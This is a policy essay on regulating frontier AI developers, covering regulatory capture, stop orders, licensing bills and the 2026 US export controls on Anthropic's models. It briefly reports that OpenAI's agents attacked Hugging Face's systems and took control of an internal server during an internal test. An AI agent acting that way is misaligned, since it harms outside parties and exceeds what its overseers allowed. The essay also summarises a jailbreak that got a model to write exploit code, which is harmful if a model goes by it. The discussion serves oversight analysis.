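Ayres and Braithwaite proposed adding a public-interest group to every regulatory relationship. The group would receive all the information the regulator has, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute over a violation. A company would then have to win over both the regulator and the group. If it had a 30 percent chance of winning over each, and those chances were independent, it would win over both only 9 percent of the time. The chances might not be independent, since one wealthy donor or a shared outlook could influence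 both. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the role, so that a complacent group could lose it.

Sharing all the information about an AI developer with an advocacy group would be dangerous, because it could include the weights of an unreleased model or test results that explain how to make a biological weapon. Officials could instead let a few experts with security clearance see this material on the group's behalf. A full right to sue would bring back the lawyer-dominated conflict that Kagan criticized. A narrower right, to demand that the regulator explain its inaction in writing within 60 days, would have exposed the delay at SVB with less litigation.

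Where governments only separated promotion from enforcement, the results have been disappointing. The Interior Department divided MMS into separate bodies for leasing, revenue and safety in 2010 and 2011. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office reported that the new safety bureau's reorganization had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. Congress largely removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, two decades before the agency certified the MAX. In May 2026 the head of the FAA still said, "It's important for the country that Boeing is successful" (Miami Herald (2026)). He may well be right, but an official who believes this will find it harder to limit Boeing's production.

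The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government body that tests frontier models, has a similar conflict. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose purpose is to promote American business. In 2025 the department also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI cannot punish anyone, so the main risk is that it will be less candid in its evaluations. The EU AI Office, which does have enforcement powers, also has a duty to encourage the development of AI.

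Rotating officials between companies prevents them from forming close friendships with staff, but it wastes what they have learned about each company. Pollution inspectors in Gujarat achieved the most when they could use their knowledge of each plant. Rotation would also do little to reduce the influence of job prospects, because the industry has so few employers. An official who moved from supervising OpenAI to supervising Anthropic could still hope to work for either.

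A ban on hiring from the laboratories would leave a regulator short of candidates. Less than 1 percent of people with AI doctorates go into government, according to a Cato Institute scholar quoted in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI before he became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor, whose first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later joined Anthropic. Neither move is evidence of favoritism. A regulator could hire such people but require them to sell their shares, keep them away from cases about a former employer, and make them wait a year before joining a company they had supervised.

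Published decisions let outsiders notice when an agency has stopped acting. The Federal Reserve kept its 31 findings about SVB confidential, partly because news of a bank's weaknesses can start a run on it. News of an AI model's weaknesses can also do harm, by helping attackers. An AI regulator could immediately publish how many faults each developer had left uncorrected and for how long, then release the details after the repairs. It could also publish the reasons whenever its managers overruled its engineers, as FAA managers did over the 787's wings. But publication does not guarantee action, since Norway's regulator has failed to act even though it publishes its audits.

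A body further from the industry can also overrule a lenient regulator. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator, which supervises many of them for the whole EU. The regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, but it had not proposed a fine and imposed one only after a board of European regulators ordered it to. No comparable board can order the European Commission to fine an AI developer.

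### Expertise, money and access

CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million but needs $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under President Trump's AI action plan, according to figures from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Axios cites. The estimate is not official, and the think tank favors a larger role for the center. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $84 million in about 15 hours, so the industry could easily fund the center through a levy. Legislators should set the levy by law, because an agency that had to negotiate its fees with developers would have another reason to please them.

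Money alone would not give CAISI access to models, because developers must consent. The European Commission can demand access under the AI Act.

In the United States, developers have also depended on the government's goodwill. Axios describes developers in the summer of 2026 negotiating releases with several agencies that sometimes disagreed, after export controls on Anthropic had shown what could happen to a company that displeased the government. Industry and government had no agreed scale for rating how serious it was when a user got around a model's safeguards. When officials have great informal power but no technical standard, a company may gain more from political goodwill than from better safety tests. Independent expertise would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, as well as the public from lenient ones.

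Experts are useful only if their advice can change a decision, and the FAA's managers overruled their own experts. An AI regulator would need enough engineers and a way to protect their judgments, such as an appeal to an outside panel.

### Whether the rules protect the largest developers

In 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each called for regulation of frontier models, including outside testing before release. Critics quoted in The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* suspect regulatory capture, because these companies have the lawyers and security teams to pass a heavy certification process, while startups and open-source developers do not.

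The objection is economically sound. If certification costs every company $25 million a year, it takes 0.05 percent of revenue from a developer that brings in $50 billion, and 25 percent from one that brings in $100 million. Europe's privacy law seems to have had a similar effect. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), found that soon after the law took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors, mostly by dropping smaller ones, and that concentration among the suppliers rose by 17 percent.

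California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which the same $25 million would be less than 5 percent of revenue. But a small company could train a model that can help someone attack a power grid, and exempting it because of its revenue would leave that danger in place. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover that company and exempt a large one whose models are harmless. Legislators could then reduce the burden on small developers by paying for their tests instead of exempting them.

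Leading companies' support for a rule is therefore weak evidence of whether it is good. The rule may restrain a race that none of them can leave on its own, and also keep out competitors. A better test is whether a duty addresses a danger at a reasonable cost, or mainly requires paperwork that only a large company can afford. Companies can also capture a regulator by keeping rules weak. Lancieri and colleagues warn that companies play governments off against one another and may end up with harmonized rules that benefit business at society's expense.

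Keeping regulators at a distance, as some people would in response to these risks, would leave them without the knowledge to judge safety. The MMS official who approved BP's plug in under 90 minutes needed to know more about the well. In AI, much of the relevant knowledge exists only inside the laboratories, and an official who reads a developer's report once a year will seldom know which test the company left out.

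A regulator can get this knowledge without letting the people who gather it decide everything. Its engineers could work closely with a developer and record what they find, while officials who have no daily contact with the developer decide whether to impose a sanction. If the developer didn't fix a fault within a set period, the case would pass to those officials automatically. Under this rule, SVB's examiners would have had to explain why the bank should get more time. These officials would still depend on the engineers' account, so they would need a few experts of their own to question it.

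## Powers to stop a model's training or release

The most severe step an AI regulator could take is to order a developer to stop training a model or withdraw it from customers. A government can also require companies to get a license from officials before releasing a model. In June 2026 the United States used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market, then asked OpenAI to hold back its next release. No statute defined when the government could stop an AI model, and developers and legislators have since proposed competing laws to do so.

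### How a stop order differs from a fine

A fine prevents harm only if a company fears it in advance, whereas a stop order prevents the harm directly. A stop order can therefore work on a company that does not realize it is being careless, provided officials notice the danger in time. A timely order also works on a judgment-proof company, one that could never pay for the accident the order prevents.

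The order delays the company instead of fining it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a developer gains $500 million by skipping a month of tests. If regulators then suspend the model for three months, and each month costs the company $500 million, it loses $1.5 billion. It will run the tests if it thinks the chance of suspension is above one in three, the same threshold as under the maximum European fine. But legislators don't have to set an amount. When a model is more valuable, the company gains more by skipping tests and also loses more from a suspension.

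Mistaken orders are expensive for the same reason. If C is the cost of stopping a model for a month, H is the harm from a possible accident, and q is the chance that the order prevents that accident, then stopping the model is worthwhile when

q × H > C.

If stopping the model costs its developer and customers $1 billion, and the accident would do $300 billion of damage, officials should act when the chance of an accident is above 1 in 300. At that threshold, 299 of every 300 orders would stop a model that would have done no harm, and each would look like a mistake afterwards. But if officials waited until an accident was more likely than not, they would accept an expected loss of up to $150 billion to save $1 billion. A short first order, such as a three-day pause, would reduce this problem. It would cost about $100 million and give experts time to test whether the danger was real, and officials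 would need stronger evidence to extend it.

Officials may also leave a very severe power unused, so they need milder versions of it, such as limiting a model to vetted customers or switching off one of its abilities. The cap on Boeing's production similarly limited output without stopping it.

Controls on release also do not prevent harm that occurs before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and an unreleased model did most of the damage. To prevent such an attack, a regulator would need power over training and internal use. Pausing a training run leaves expensive chips idle but does not destroy the work, because the developer can save the run and resume it later. But officials have to know that the run is under way, and they have little reason to look for a model that has not been announced.

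Finally, a stop order works only while the developer controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off within hours, but a company that has published the model's weights cannot retrieve the copies.

### The export controls on Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners that defend software. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

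The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Their prompts made Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic said less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. If so, the order did little to stop attackers, because they could have used another model.

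That evidence comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake, and the government has not published its own. Anthropic also says that the government's testers at CAISI examined its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Still, officials who receive a report of a jailbreak three days after a release may reasonably want time to investigate. The order's breadth and lack of explanation are harder to defend than the decision to investigate.

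Its legal basis was also weak. Under American export law, the Commerce Department can send a company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement without the usual public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Lawfare found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. But according to the Harvard Law Review, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet applied to foreigners of every nationality. The letter did not explain what military use the models made possible.

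The department made the decision largely alone. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026). The export control statute also exempts such decisions from the ordinary court review of agency action, so Anthropic could not easily appeal.

Anthropic negotiated instead, and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work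 with the government on future releases.

The models were unavailable to most customers for about 18 days. A developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion, a fifth of it from the suspended models, would lose about $490 million in revenue over that period if no customers switched to its other products. This is far more than any fine in the American state laws.

### OpenAI's release and the voluntary review

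Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on reviewing new models. It directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models." Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, and it gives companies no rights enforceable in court.

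The review period was a compromise. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group.

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while agencies were still designing this process. Two White House offices asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American AI company before a release. A source told Axios that officials made the request because the model's abilities resembled those of Mythos. OpenAI gave about 20 companies access on June 26. It had expected a staggered release but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI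 releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the arrangement a short-term step that should not become "the long-term default," because it kept good tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions. On July 9 the company released it to the public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*

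The government described its role inconsistently. When it lifted the controls on Anthropic, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*, 2026). A week later, a source said the administration had approved GPT-5.6, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

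The administration presented its finished framework to companies in early August but did not publish it. Sources told Axios that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define those abilities or risks. Axios reported in September that meeting attendees could not scan or photograph the document, and that it contained no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release. An incident of this kind had happened at Hugging Face a few weeks before companies saw the framework.

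### Whether review under such a threat is cooperative

The reviews used cooperative methods. Officials and engineers tested the models together, both companies changed their products, and neither went to court. The threat in the background does not by itself make the process adversarial. In Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, persuasion works because there is a severe sanction at the top.

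But their theory also assumes that a company can avoid the sanction by obeying a rule. In June neither developer could know what would satisfy the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at Wharton, who called the result a "backdoor licensing regime." Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who proposed private certifiers for AI, said the informal system had "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power." Some observers suspected that officials had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February.

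Without a clear rule on when to suspend a model, a regulator can use the threat of suspension to extract concessions that do nothing for safety. In the bargaining model, a company that sees a 40 percent chance of a $500 million loss from suspension will concede up to $200 million to avoid it. Under a clear rule about dangerous abilities, the company could reduce that chance only by making its model safer.

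A clear trigger might have prevented the export-control order against Anthropic. Anthropic later began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for how serious a jailbreak is, and one source told Axios that such a scale might have averted the order. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the technique in the Amazon report would score close to zero on added ability. Such a scale would also have forced the government to treat companies alike, because a technique that worked equally well on rival models would have justified restricting all of them or none.

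A right of appeal would have helped only if it were fast, because the controls lasted 18 days and an ordinary lawsuit takes months. The temporary restraining order used in American courts is a suitable model. When a judge issues one without hearing the other side, it expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to an extension. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to justify its order to a judge by June 26.

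An appeal would not have helped OpenAI, because it had received a request and had no order to challenge. A fixed deadline would have helped more. The company began showing GPT-5.6 to officials about a month before the limited release. A 30-day deadline counted from the first of those meetings would have expired around the time of that release, 13 days before the public got the model.

Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a hacking test would help developers prepare for it and could teach attackers new techniques. But the government could keep the test questions secret while publishing who decides, how long the decision may take and what a company can do if it disagrees. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important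 technology. Fortune (2026) reports that much of the industry did not know which companies would get early access to the most capable models. Early access is a commercial advantage, so this secrecy also affects competition.

### Who would hold the power

The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published a plan for regulating frontier AI in the summer of 2026. All three want a single body that can set standards, certify developers and restrict access to dangerous models. The Next Web compares the institutions on which they based their plans.

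Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that could block a model's release. This is the most direct way to stop a model, because the agency would have its own legal authority and could act in a day. But it would also have the same weakness as the FAA, which could refuse to certify Boeing's aircraft but had too few staff to check what the company told it.

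Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American stockbrokers fund and a federal agency oversees. Industry fees could pay for engineers that a government agency could not afford. FINRA can expel a broker from the business, and the broker can appeal to the federal agency and then to a court. But Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews, so a developer that expected to fail could stay out. The nuclear industry's own inspectors criticized the Peach Bottom power plant for more than two years before a federal regulator shut it down.

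Altman proposes an international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would use access to AI models and markets as leverage. Of the plans discussed here, only his is designed mainly for developers outside the United States. The atomic agency can inspect and report but cannot close a reactor. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later. An AI forum would similarly depend on its members to cut off a country that ignored it.

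The three designs could work together. An industry-funded body could test models, a national agency could order developers to stop training or release, and an international forum could coordinate how developers in other countries are treated. The national agency matters most when a danger is urgent, because neither an industry body without compulsory membership nor an international forum could reliably stop a model the same day.

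### What the bills would require

Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill and shared it with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of catastrophe. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

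The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would permanently prohibit AI that could outperform people at most intellectual tasks or take control away from them, and temporarily halt work on certain other advanced models. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that qualifying models would need authorization from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and its approval before release. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it.

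The FRONTIER Act relies on audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports, according to the lawmakers' summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Schatz–Warner bill's reported sanction is a daily fine.

| Bill | What allows a stop | Who decides | Who has to prove what | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | Federal judge in Washington, D.C., at Commerce's request | Government must show a foreseeable, near-term risk; required certainty not reported | No special terms reported; federal law normally allows appeals against injunctions |
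| Sanders–Casar | Developing a qualifying model without authorization, or dangerous capabilities | New federal department | Company must obtain approval first; standard not reported | Not reported |
| FRONTIER Act | No stop power reported | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Schatz–Warner | No stop power reported | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Anthropic's draft and the Sanders–Casar bill differ most in whether a model can be on the market while a decision about it is pending. Under a licensing law like the Sanders–Casar bill, a model stays off the market until officials approve it, so a slow review delays safe models too. If each month of delay costs a developer $500 million, a 60-day review costs it about $1 billion. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays in use until a judge stops it, so if the court takes 60 days to rule, a dangerous model can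 keep running for that time. Licensing is therefore easier to justify for the few models whose failure could be catastrophic, while court orders are easier to justify for the rest.

Anthropic's draft would probably have protected Anthropic in June. To persuade a judge, Commerce would have had to connect the Amazon report to a near-term risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and weaker models could apparently do the same things. That would have been good if Anthropic's account is accurate, but the company had an obvious interest in setting the threshold high.

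The draft might also have been too slow to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. On July 5, when OpenAI learned that its agents controlled an internal server, nobody had suffered serious damage. A judge could still have found a foreseeable risk of a larger cyberattack, since the threshold covers risk as well as actual harm. But Commerce would have had only six days to learn of the problem, gather evidence and win its case. Congress could let the department order a pause of a few days on its own, then require a judge's approval to extend it.

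The Sanders–Casar bill would more clearly cover training, because a company would need permission before developing a model. But officials would have to judge abilities that the model did not yet have. They could instead base the license on the developer's precautions, such as isolated test networks, and require the company to stop and seek new permission if test results crossed a set threshold.

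### Prison terms for managers

The Sanders–Casar bill would also let courts imprison certain company decision-makers for up to 20 years if they recklessly violated the law. A chief executive can be imprisoned even if the company is bankrupt and cannot pay a fine. An employer also cannot serve a manager's sentence, as it can often pay a manager's fine. The threat of prison could help a cautious executive resist pressure from investors to release a model before its tests are finished.

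In most criminal law, recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. Prosecutors would therefore have to show what a particular manager knew, which is difficult in a company where hundreds of people build each model. A jury acquitted the only Boeing employee charged over the 737 MAX. Managers might also avoid learning about risks, just as a company may avoid tests that could reveal problems that are expensive to fix.

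American food and drug law handles this differently. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket company's president after inspectors found rodents in a warehouse. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the violation and failed to, not that he intended it. A similar rule would remove a manager's reason to stay ignorant. But Park paid a small fine, and a 20-year sentence without proof of recklessness would be hard to defend.

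Severe personal penalties could also discourage companies from reporting incidents. An executive who might go to prison has more reason to hide a near miss than one whose employer might pay a fine. Legislators could reduce this danger by limiting the longest prison sentences to people who conceal a serious risk or defy a stop order. Both acts are deliberate and leave clearer evidence than a poor judgment about safety. Legislators could also set lighter penalties for managers who report promptly.

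### Moving abroad or into secrecy

Opponents argue that strict domestic powers would send AI development elsewhere. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned in June that restricting American models would undercut the country in its race with rivals, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). American developers also compete with increasingly capable Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. If customers switch to those models, the United States loses their business and its influence over how the developers they rely on handle risk.

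Moving abroad would often save a commercial developer little. Suppose an American licensing law costs a company $1 billion a year, and American customers bring in $25 billion. If the law applies to every model offered to those customers, moving the company's headquarters would not avoid the cost. The company would have to stop selling to Americans and give up the $25 billion. The EU's AI Act similarly applies to American developers that sell in Europe.

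Restricting access to a market has no effect on a developer that doesn't need customers there, such as a foreign military laboratory. Governments have more leverage over such a developer through chips, because training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialized chips. A government could allow exports of these chips only to data centers that report large training runs and obey stop orders. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls can work only at physical chokepoints, where officials can count goods by serial number. It uses this argument to oppose the controls on Fable, but the same reasoning supports controls on chips.

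Chip controls have weaknesses too. Smugglers can move the chips, companies can rent computing power in another country, and a seller cannot easily recover chips it has already shipped. The controls also become less effective as engineers learn to train a given model with less computing power, or as China makes better chips of its own. The United States would need help from its allies, because a Taiwanese company manufactures most of the advanced chips and a Dutch company makes the machines that print their finest features.

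The American government also weakens its leverage if it acts unpredictably. In June it cut off every foreign user of two leading models in one evening, without a public explanation. This showed foreign governments that the United States could withdraw access, and gave them a reason to pay for alternatives. If access depended on published safety conditions, a country that met them would have less reason to switch.

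Secrecy may be a more immediate problem than relocation. A developer that cannot release a model can still use it internally, to write software or help design the next model. If regulators can block only the release, developers have more reason to do this. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs a building full of chips and a great deal of electricity. But to learn what the company is doing with the finished model, officials still need inspections, logs and employees willing to talk.
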